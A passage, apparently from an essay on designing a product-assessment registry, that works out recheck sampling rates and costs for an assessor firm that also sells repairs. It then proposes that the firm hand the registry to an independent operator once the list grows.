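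Rechecks are the most expensive item, but the repair field shows where to concentrate them. In the earlier model, the chance of exposure had to exceed 12 percent to keep a firm with all three roles honest about its own repairs, but only 6 percent if the firm sold no repairs. Suppose 200 products are on the list, and the assessor sold repairs for 40 of them. Rechecking 20 percent of those 40 and 7 percent of the rest takes about 19 rechecks a year, compared with 40 if the 20 percent rate applied to every product. At $8,000 each, the 19 rechecks would cost about $760 a year per listed product. A university laboratory could do the work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat. The panel should draw the sample so that the firm can't prepare for it.

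These measures catch a firm that invents faults only when a client uses the sixth term to get a second opinion. They also don't stop the owner from trying to change the rules once buyers depend on the list. The founding contract should therefore set the point at which the firm must hand the registry to a separate operator. That point could be when three unrelated assessors are filing records, or when a government first requires a listing. The owner gives up little by agreeing to this while the list is still small, at 200 entries for example.
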